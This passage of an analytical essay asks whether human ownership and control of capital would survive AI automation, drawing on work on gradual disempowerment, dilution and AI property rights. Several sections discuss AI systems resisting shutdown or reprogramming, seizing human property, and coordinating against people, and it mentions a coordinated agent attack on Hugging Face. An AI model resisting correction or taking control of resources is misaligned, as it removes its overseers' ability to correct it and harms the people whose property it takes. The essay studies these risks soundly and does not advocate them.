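Trade between companies is harmless in itself. A flour mill sells mostly to bakeries, and nobody thinks the miller has lost control of the mill. The chain of sales ends with people who eat bread. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of the American economy, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025). Companies in the production web could keep buying from one another to build more capacity, with no consumer at the end of the chain. They would have to reinvest nearly everything they earned, as the family's harshest rival did, and owners who could see this happening would have good reason to ask for dividends.

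Several researchers who discussed the story with Critch objected that a company could do what its shareholders wanted, automate fully, produce as efficiently as any other, and still pay them. They asked why its automated chief executive would not meet with the board and explain where things were heading. Critch answered that the board would already have told it not to. In his account, the two at first meet regularly to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board cancels them, even though the system warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board wishes the others would stop cancelling meetings, but a board that stopped alone would put its own company at a disadvantage.

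In Critch's answer, competition causes owners' ignorance, and how convincing this is depends on how much the meetings cost. Suppose a yearly audit and a few days of discussion cost the bakery family 0.25 per batch. Its growth falls from 10% to 9.5%, and after 30 years it is still 87% of the size of a rival that skipped the audit and reinvested everything, which a family could accept. If the meetings had to be frequent enough to delay ordinary orders, the chain would lose customers and the cost would be much higher. His critics thought a system that drifted so far between meetings had never adopted its owners' aims. If so, the problem is how to build a better system.

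Owners may be unable to prevent a harm even when they know their firms are causing it. Suppose the owners of every farm and bakery in a valley knew that together they were emptying its reservoir. Any owner who used less water would lose business to the rest, and the reservoir would empty anyway. Each owner would still control a firm, but none could save the reservoir alone. They would need an agreement or a law, and competition law might make an agreement between rivals difficult.

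### Using AI and giving up the choice of ends

Writers on AI often move quickly from the claim that firms must use AI to the claim that people will lose control of those firms. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to be at a serious disadvantage, and perhaps unable to compete. They argue that people would have less and less influence over economic decisions even if they kept much of their wealth. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the point more strongly in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They think that replacing human managers will soon seem inevitable, because any firm that refuses will fall behind, and that a series of sensible decisions to save time or money will end with AI systems in effective control.

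The first part of this argument is strong, since a family that approved every flour order would lose to a chain that didn't. But the family doesn't need to choose its goals as often as the bakeries order flour. Deciding once a year that the bread should come from county grain takes an afternoon, and a system can follow that instruction as quickly as any other. The grain may cost more, but the family can accept the lower profit within the limits described above.

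The need to use AI does not by itself force owners to stop choosing their firms' goals. It would if owners had no spare profit and no advantage over their rivals, and if those rivals reinvested everything and could copy any improvement at once. Few industries are like that today, though automation might bring some of them closer. Even without such extreme competition, owners could lose the choice if they could not tell whether their system was following the goals they set. They would then need a way to check, which might cost much less than approving every decision.

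Hendrycks and colleagues point out that owners can also lose the ability to change course later, because people who stop running things forget how, and switching off the systems becomes more expensive every year. A family can guard against this by keeping an older system in working order or a few trained bakers on the payroll, but rivals that save the money will look more efficient as long as nothing goes wrong. Competition therefore puts the most pressure on precautions whose value appears only in a crisis.

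A rule that applied to every firm would remove much of that pressure. If the law required all bakery chains to have an annual audit and a tested way of running without their usual system, at a cost to each of 0.25 per batch, the price would settle at about 100.25 and no chain would be at a disadvantage for complying. This could work for bread within one country, because fresh loaves don't travel far. Software firms would still face rivals in countries without the rule.

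## Whether human ownership would last

The bakery family could still lose control of its business over time, even with a system that follows its instructions, an audit it trusts and enough profit to buy county grain. The family's legal title has value only while courts enforce it. The title is also worth less if other owners come to hold nearly everything else, because the bakeries compete with those owners for flour, electricity and premises.

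Dilution is a fall in the share of all productive assets that a group owns, even while its absolute wealth grows. A diluted family of bakery owners would still own all its ovens. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild and a severe form of disempowerment that could follow. In relative disempowerment, the mild form, people stay rich or grow richer but direct a shrinking part of the economy. The family could go on baking as it liked. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy. The family might then have to sell the bakeries to pay the electricity bill.

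### Landowners after industrialisation

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that human ownership would be diluted even if people owned all the capital when AI began to automate the economy and the change were peaceful and lawful. He compares human owners to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which controlled politics and owned most of the land, then the main form of capital. Factories, canals and railways needed enormous investment, so landowners should have done well. Yet within one or two centuries they had gone from ruling society to playing a minor part in it at best, in many countries without violence.

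Millidge's first explanation is that capital changed its form. Industrialists started with far less than the landowners, but factories could expand much faster than estates. He expects AI to create new forms of capital too, including AI systems, computing power and others that nobody can predict. People who own today's assets might be slow to switch because switching is expensive and the new assets are hard to understand.

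Millidge doubts that investors can avoid this problem by owning a share of everything. In an economic upheaval, most growth comes from a few sectors and from new firms, which an index of established companies leaves out. Even now an outsider cannot buy a share of every start-up in Silicon Valley, and a pension fund that comes close does so through a chain of intermediaries who each take a cut. Some of the fastest-growing firms also hardly need investors. Many early industrialists, for example, bought one mill with a small loan and used its profits to buy the next.

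Owners also lose value when they know less than the people who use their assets. A landlord can charge a farmer nearly everything a field yields beyond what the farmer needs to live on, because both know what it will produce. He knows much less about factories. Suppose a farmer pays him 10 a year for a field, and a manufacturer wants it for a mill. The field is worth either 100 or 60 a year to the manufacturer, with equal probability, and only the manufacturer knows which. If the landlord asks for 100, he gets it half the time and otherwise rents to the farmer for 10, so he averages 55. He does better by asking for 60, which the manufacturer always accepts. Since the field is worth 80 to the manufacturer on average, the manufacturer keeps a quarter of its value and can use it to buy land of his own. Millidge calls this leakage, and expects investors to know as little about ventures run by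 AI agents as landlords knew about mills.

The history fits this account but does not show how much each cause contributed. Millidge gives no figures for the landowners' wealth, and death duties and wider voting rights worked against them over the same period. He also points out that the landowners' descendants probably live better than they would have without industrialisation.

### What a leak does over time

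Millidge argues that in a growing economy, the original owners can keep their position only if they capture all the new value. If they lose 1% of their share to newcomers in every round of investment, they hold 0.99ⁿ of the total after n rounds, which is about half after 69 rounds. If the economy grew by 5% a round, it would by then be about 29 times its original size, and the original owners would be about 14 times as rich as when they started.

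The danger depends on how long a round lasts, which Millidge leaves open except to say that rounds come faster when growth is faster. One way to put years on it is to assume that newcomers take a fraction ℓ of each year's growth, and that the economy grows at a rate g. Each year the original owners' share is then multiplied by

(1 + (1 − ℓ)g) / (1 + g).

| Growth per year | Years until the original owners hold half, if newcomers take 1% of growth | The same, if newcomers take 50% of growth |
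|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 2,400 | 47 |
| 10% | about 760 | 15 |
| 30% | about 300 | 6 |

On these assumptions, a 1% leak would take centuries to matter. Millidge thinks the real figure is much higher because existing owners today probably get less than half of new value, though he offers no data for this. If he is right, growth of 30% a year would halve the original owners' share in about six years, but their wealth would more than double, so they might not feel that they were losing anything.

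Owners can keep votes longer than they keep wealth. A group with ten-vote shares keeps most of a company's votes until its stake falls to one eleventh. If the stake shrinks by 1% a round, that takes about 239 rounds, instead of 69 with one-vote shares. But this works only in companies that the group already controls, and Millidge expects most growth to come from new companies.

### Who receives the leak

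Millidge's newcomers are AI agents that hold their own capital. Without them, his calculation does not apply to people as a whole. If only people can own things, the leaked value goes to other people, such as the founder of a rival bakery chain or an engineer with shares in a new software firm. The aristocracy likewise lost its position to other people, the industrialists. The human share of all assets would stay at 100% however fast the value leaked.

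Most legal systems do not currently let an AI system own property in its own name. Assets could still pass out of human control through a company that an AI system runs, and legal records would not show the loss of control.

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives a different reason to expect existing owners to stop losing their share of wealth to newcomers. New fortunes now come largely from founders and early employees, who own much of a firm while it grows fastest. Trammell and Patel call the resulting turnover "wealth churn". It would end once the entrepreneurs were themselves AI systems that somebody owned and could leave to their children, because the gains from new firms would then go to the people who already owned those systems.

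### When capital does all the work

Trammell and Patel start from Thomas Piketty's 2013 claim that wealth keeps concentrating unless redistribution or disasters interrupt it. They think he was wrong about the past. A workshop with more hammers than workers gains little from another hammer, while each worker becomes more valuable. As owners accumulated capital, they therefore lowered their own returns and raised wages, and capital's share of income in rich countries stayed between about 20% and 40%. Robots that can do all the work would remove this check. Extra machines would stay useful without extra workers, and nearly all income would go to their owners.

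In that world, Trammell and Patel expect almost everything to end up with people who start out rich, save most of their income and invest for long-run growth. Few people would start out rich, since the richest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares and the poorest half own 1%. Trammell and Patel also partly agree with Millidge, because they doubt that ordinary savers could buy into the fastest-growing firms. Privately held firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now, and mostly large investors can invest in them. On this account, humans would still own firms, but very few people would use their ownership to set any firm's goals.

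The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but thinks several premises are unstated and unlikely. These include that people remain the main holders of capital, that they can still make sensible investment decisions when AI systems far outthink them, and that everybody respects private property indefinitely and at any scale.

Trammell and Patel expect patient owners who save a great deal to gain a growing share of capital, and an AI system that owned property might spend nothing on itself. Suppose capital returns 20% a year, people spend half their return, and AI owners reinvest all of theirs. Even if people began with 99% of all capital, AI owners would hold more than people after about 53 years. Trammell and Patel's prediction therefore depends on AI systems remaining property, while Millidge's depends on AI systems becoming owners.

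Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes Trammell and Patel's claims that workers' share of income will fall to nothing and that only a global, progressive tax on capital could then keep inequality from becoming extreme. Trammell and Patel admit that such a tax would be hard to collect. If capital earned 5% a year, an investor who sent all new investment to a low-tax country would need around a decade to have twice as much there as at home. At 100% a year, it would take one year.

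Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* had already given reasons to doubt a similar prediction by the essayist Rudolf Laine, that the distribution of wealth would freeze once AI did all the work. Voters who tolerate rich entrepreneurs might not tolerate immortal, unemployed plutocrats, and could tax them until their wealth grew more slowly than the economy, which Alexander finds fairly likely. Rich people might also divide their fortunes among many children, though he doubts that enough of them would. Such taxes and inheritance would move wealth between people without changing the share that humans own. He also considers a change so complete that property stops meaning anything, which would end the human share altogether.

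In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (Astral Codex Ten, January 2026), Alexander replies to readers who fear joining a "permanent underclass". He calls capture by a few oligarchs a "tiny shoreline" between human extinction and abundance for everyone. He gives no probabilities, but if he is right, who owns the shares matters a great deal in only a small part of the possible futures.

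### Why a state would enforce the title

Like the theory of residual control rights, all of these forecasts except Alexander's last possibility assume that someone will keep enforcing property rights. Patel, writing alone, says that if AI outcompetes people economically, their whole stake in the future will depend on whether today's laws, contracts and property rights survive.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have served their citizens partly because they needed them to work, pay taxes and fight. States had a reason to build schools when they needed skilled workers, and to extend political rights when they needed willing soldiers. They also rely on most people obeying the law and paying their taxes without being forced. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may give citizens more influence over the state than elections do. States that seized property in the past still needed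 people afterwards, but a state that ran on AI would not.

Drago makes a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (later expanded into a series of essays with the same title, Drago and Laine 2025) by comparing AI to oil. He thinks governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money or can threaten their hold on power. He lists courts that protect property rights among the things governments provide for this reason. Governments that live on oil revenue have less need to provide them. Drago expects governments to depend on taxes from AI companies in the same way, though they are far from doing so now. Corporate taxes brought in 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, and 6.5% in the United States.

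Drago's own evidence shows that dependence is only part of the explanation. He cites research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014 and had each kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births to 9 in Oman, and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Neither ruler needed his people's labour to sell the oil. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by how each elite judged the threats to its rule. Researchers disagree about how often resource wealth makes governments worse.

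Drago is mainly concerned with schools, wages and welfare, and shareholders may be in a different position. A state that depends on taxes from automated firms needs those firms to prosper, so it has a reason to protect them from theft and fraud. But it has less reason to care who owns them, because the bakery chain would pay the same tax if the government gave it to a political ally.

Automation would also make such a seizure easier. A government that took the chain from a family with 200 staff would need the staff to keep working, and some of them might leave or strike. If everything the business needed were an alienable asset, the government could have the chain running again the next morning. Automation protects an owner from staff who walk out, but it also makes the firm worth more to whoever seizes it.

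### People who are paid without working

States already support many people whose work they do not need. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, note that essentially every developed country makes large transfers to elderly, disabled and destitute people. They see no law of nature that would stop these transfers from continuing indefinitely. In their account, rich taxpayers make one another pay. If one cheats, the others' taxes fund the courts that force the cheat to pay, and any of the others who cheated would be treated the same way.

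Patel thinks relations between people and AI systems might come to resemble those between old people and the workers taxed to support them. He estimates that an American with a six-figure salary gives up about a fifth of it to old people. The worker isn't devoted to their welfare, but paying is easier than emigrating or becoming an outlaw. The same worker might well leave if the tax were 99%, so Patel argues that people should not ask too much of AI systems either.

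Pensioners can vote, used to work, and receive money from people who expect to grow old themselves. None of this would be true of human shareholders supported by machines, which weakens the comparison. A commenter on Patel's essay could think of few or no groups that had lost all their economic power but kept their political power, and cited the European aristocracy as having lost both. But transfers to people with severe lifelong disabilities show that some support persists without past work or any expectation of a return.

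### Whether AI systems would respect human property

Guive Assadi, who works at a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, thinks AI systems could have a selfish reason to leave human property alone. In *The case for AI property rights*, he asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska, whose wealth he puts at about $1 trillion, when they could change the constitution and would win a war. He thinks the main reason is that everyone else would then fear being next, and people who fear losing their property stop working and investing.

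One proposal is to give AI systems property, so that they too would fear losing it if other owners' property were taken. The systems would only need to find it easier to keep the rule that owners keep what they own than to agree on a new rule about whose property was safe. They would not need to like people or need anything from them.

Suppose people own a share h of all wealth and AI systems own the rest. If the systems seize the human share and divide it in proportion to what each already has, their total rises from 1 − h to 1. If the seizure also creates a probability p that each system will later lose everything in the same way, it stops being worthwhile once p is greater than h. When people own 40% of all wealth, it takes more than a 40% chance of later loss to deter the systems, but when people own 1%, anything over 1% is enough. Dilution would make the remaining human property less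 tempting to seize, though seizing a very small share might also make the other owners less afraid of being next.

Assadi's historical evidence is Soviet "War Communism", under which the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921. In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40% and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60%. Russia was fighting a civil war after its losses in the First World War, so the policy did not cause all of this decline. The Bolsheviks also took property from nearly everyone, whereas the danger for humans is that only their property would be seized.

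Mowshowitz notes that states have often taken the property of a wealthy but powerless group while protecting everyone else's, and expects that AI systems might do the same to human owners. Assadi argues that such seizures can hurt the taker. After the United States drove the Cherokee off land that treaties had promised them, he argues, other tribes became less willing to negotiate and later wars cost more. But white settlers' land titles remained secure, so the seizure did not undermine property in general. Assadi himself treats the British colonisation of Tasmania as the most plausible case in which taking everything served the takers' interests.

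The interviewer, Daniel Filan, presses the same point, suggesting that AI systems could clearly distinguish owners who produce something from owners who do not, and take property only from the second group. Assadi replies that every AI system can expect to become obsolete, because better ones will replace it. A system that had helped to establish that useless owners may lose their property would risk losing its own once it could no longer earn. This reply requires AI to keep improving for a long time. Filan suggests that developers might upgrade old systems so that they never became useless, and Assadi answers that people might then be upgraded as well.

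Assadi says his argument fails in two cases. A single system far ahead of all others would have nobody to fear, and systems that could coordinate perfectly could seize human property and still trust one another afterwards. He thinks AI will coordinate better than people do but not perfectly, and he puts the chance that AI suddenly accelerates its own development at 5–10%. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is some reason to take the risk from coordination seriously, although the agents that joined it probably ran on closely related models.

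### Property rights for AI systems

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein also want AI systems to have property rights, but for a different reason. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib says that treating AI systems as the property of their makers or owners probably makes a catastrophe more likely. *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that if an AI system's goals match a company's by 40%, the company will want to switch it off or reprogram it when it can have one that matches by 80%. The system could not then achieve its goals, so it has a reason to resist. The power to replace a system, which gives owners much of their control, is therefore also a cause of conflict.

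They describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, though both would be better off at peace. In a made-up example, peace without trade is worth 3 to each side, a surprise attack gives the attacker 4 and the victim 0, and open conflict leaves each with 1. Attacking gets a side 4 instead of 3 against a peaceful opponent and 1 instead of 0 against a hostile one, so both sides attack and each ends up with 1.

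Salib and Goldstein argue that a law protecting AI systems from arbitrary shutdown would not solve this, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as the systems became more capable, and because any protection one side gained would be a loss to the other. They propose giving AI systems rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as corporations already have. A system might then supply a cure for a disease in return for computing power to use as it wished. Each such exchange leaves both sides better off, and no single one is large enough to be worth a war. If years of trade raise each side's payoff from peace by 2, from 3 to 5, attacking a peaceful opponent for a payoff of 4 is no longer the better choice. Attacking is still better against an opponent that is about to attack, so trade makes peace possible but does not guarantee it. Salib and Goldstein accept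 that conflict could still arise in many ways.

Their argument requires people to have something to sell. They think people may be able to sell their work for longer than many expect, even if AI becomes better at everything, because an AI system whose time is extremely valuable would gain by paying people to do simple jobs. Mowshowitz quotes a reply from Paul Crowley, who asks why anyone would hire him if AI could do his work better for less than he spends on food.

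Assadi's version does not depend on human labour. People could live entirely on what they own, and AI systems would respect their property because they fear one another. Salib and Goldstein's systems instead keep the peace in order to trade with people. Assadi also notes that Salib and Goldstein take the systems' goals as given, but he expects property rights to improve those goals, because a company would recover its training costs only if it built systems that wanted to pay it back.

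Owners would give something up under either proposal. If the bakery's system could demand wages and refuse work, the family would again depend on a workforce that it did not own. In Assadi's picture, people could own land, shops and the companies that make AI, but not the AI systems. The systems' savings would also be the leak that Millidge describes. People would gain some security for the property they kept, but they would have to accept that it would become a shrinking share of the total.

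### From basic income to kill switches

Trammell and Ho address the same problem by comparing proposals for supporting people through redistribution after AI has taken over most work. They rank the proposals by how much control each gives people over the capital that produces their income.

| Proposal | What each person has | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners of the robots | The owners |
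| Universal basic income | A regular payment, and a vote for the government that taxes the firms | The government |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from shares that the government holds and votes | The government, companies and courts |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own, perhaps with votes | Companies and courts |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Equipment of their own, with a device that directs it, stops it or destroys it | Nobody, as long as the device works |

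They include philanthropy to show one end of the scale and know of nobody who proposes relying on it. A sovereign fund gives people more control than basic income because a shareholder can influence a company, and collect its dividends, wherever it moves. Owning shares directly gives them more still, because they do not need the government to pass the money on. This order is not strict, since a democratic government that voted its shares vigorously might give its citizens more control than millions of small shareholders, who seldom have reason to study what they vote on.

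People given cash could buy shares or a family farm themselves, but Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a government might hand out capital instead. People used to living on wages might save too little. Concentrated ownership might give the richest too much power over everyone else, so each person's shares would help protect other people too. And a government might buy or manage the assets more cheaply than millions of people could separately.

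Unlike the other forms of control, a kill switch lets someone physically stop a machine without relying on others to enforce the decision. A shareholder who wins a vote needs directors to act on it, a court to compel them if they refuse, and police to back the court. Trammell and Ho compare the kill switch to a strike. Workers can withhold their labour without asking permission, and people who no longer work could switch off some of the capital instead.

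A switch that can only stop a machine does not let the person holding it set a firm's goals directly. The family could stop the system from baking frozen dough by turning off the ovens, but then it would have no bread. The switch does help in bargaining, as the power company's right to dismiss the mine manager did. If 10,000 people each held the switch to one of a firm's 10,000 ovens, however, one person acting alone could cut output by only 0.01% and would lose the income from that oven. Many people would have to act together, as strikers do, and anyone who left an oven on could keep their income while the others won the concession. A device that let people redirect equipment would come closer to real control, but each person would have to know what to tell the equipment to do.

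Trammell and Ho concede that the proposal may sound cartoonish and that, "done wrong", it would carry "immense risks", since it would build the means to destroy critical infrastructure into the infrastructure itself. A hacker, an accident or a small group of angry people could shut down a power station that a hospital depended on. Trammell and Ho describe the idea as an intrusive and unprecedented change, and include it to show how far tangible control could go. They also think fears about basic income may be too fatalistic, since states have long supported people who do not work.

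In their earlier essay, Trammell and Patel suggested that people whose work was no longer needed might keep political power if they could cause enough damage. A reader, apparently Kulveit, objected in a comment that weapons such as engineered viruses threaten people much more than machines, and that a government would have a strong reason to reduce a population that could threaten it. Kill switches avoid the first problem because they act on the machines. They do not avoid the second, because any government or AI system that disliked the switches would want to disable them or move production to equipment without them.

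Switches fitted to today's AI chips might lose their effect without anyone disabling them. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that specialised AI chips lose 30% of their value a year. At that rate, the chips fitted with switches today would keep about 17% of their value after five years, and the rest of the computing power would be in newer ones. Somebody would have to fit switches to each new generation of chips, so people would still depend on a government willing to require it.
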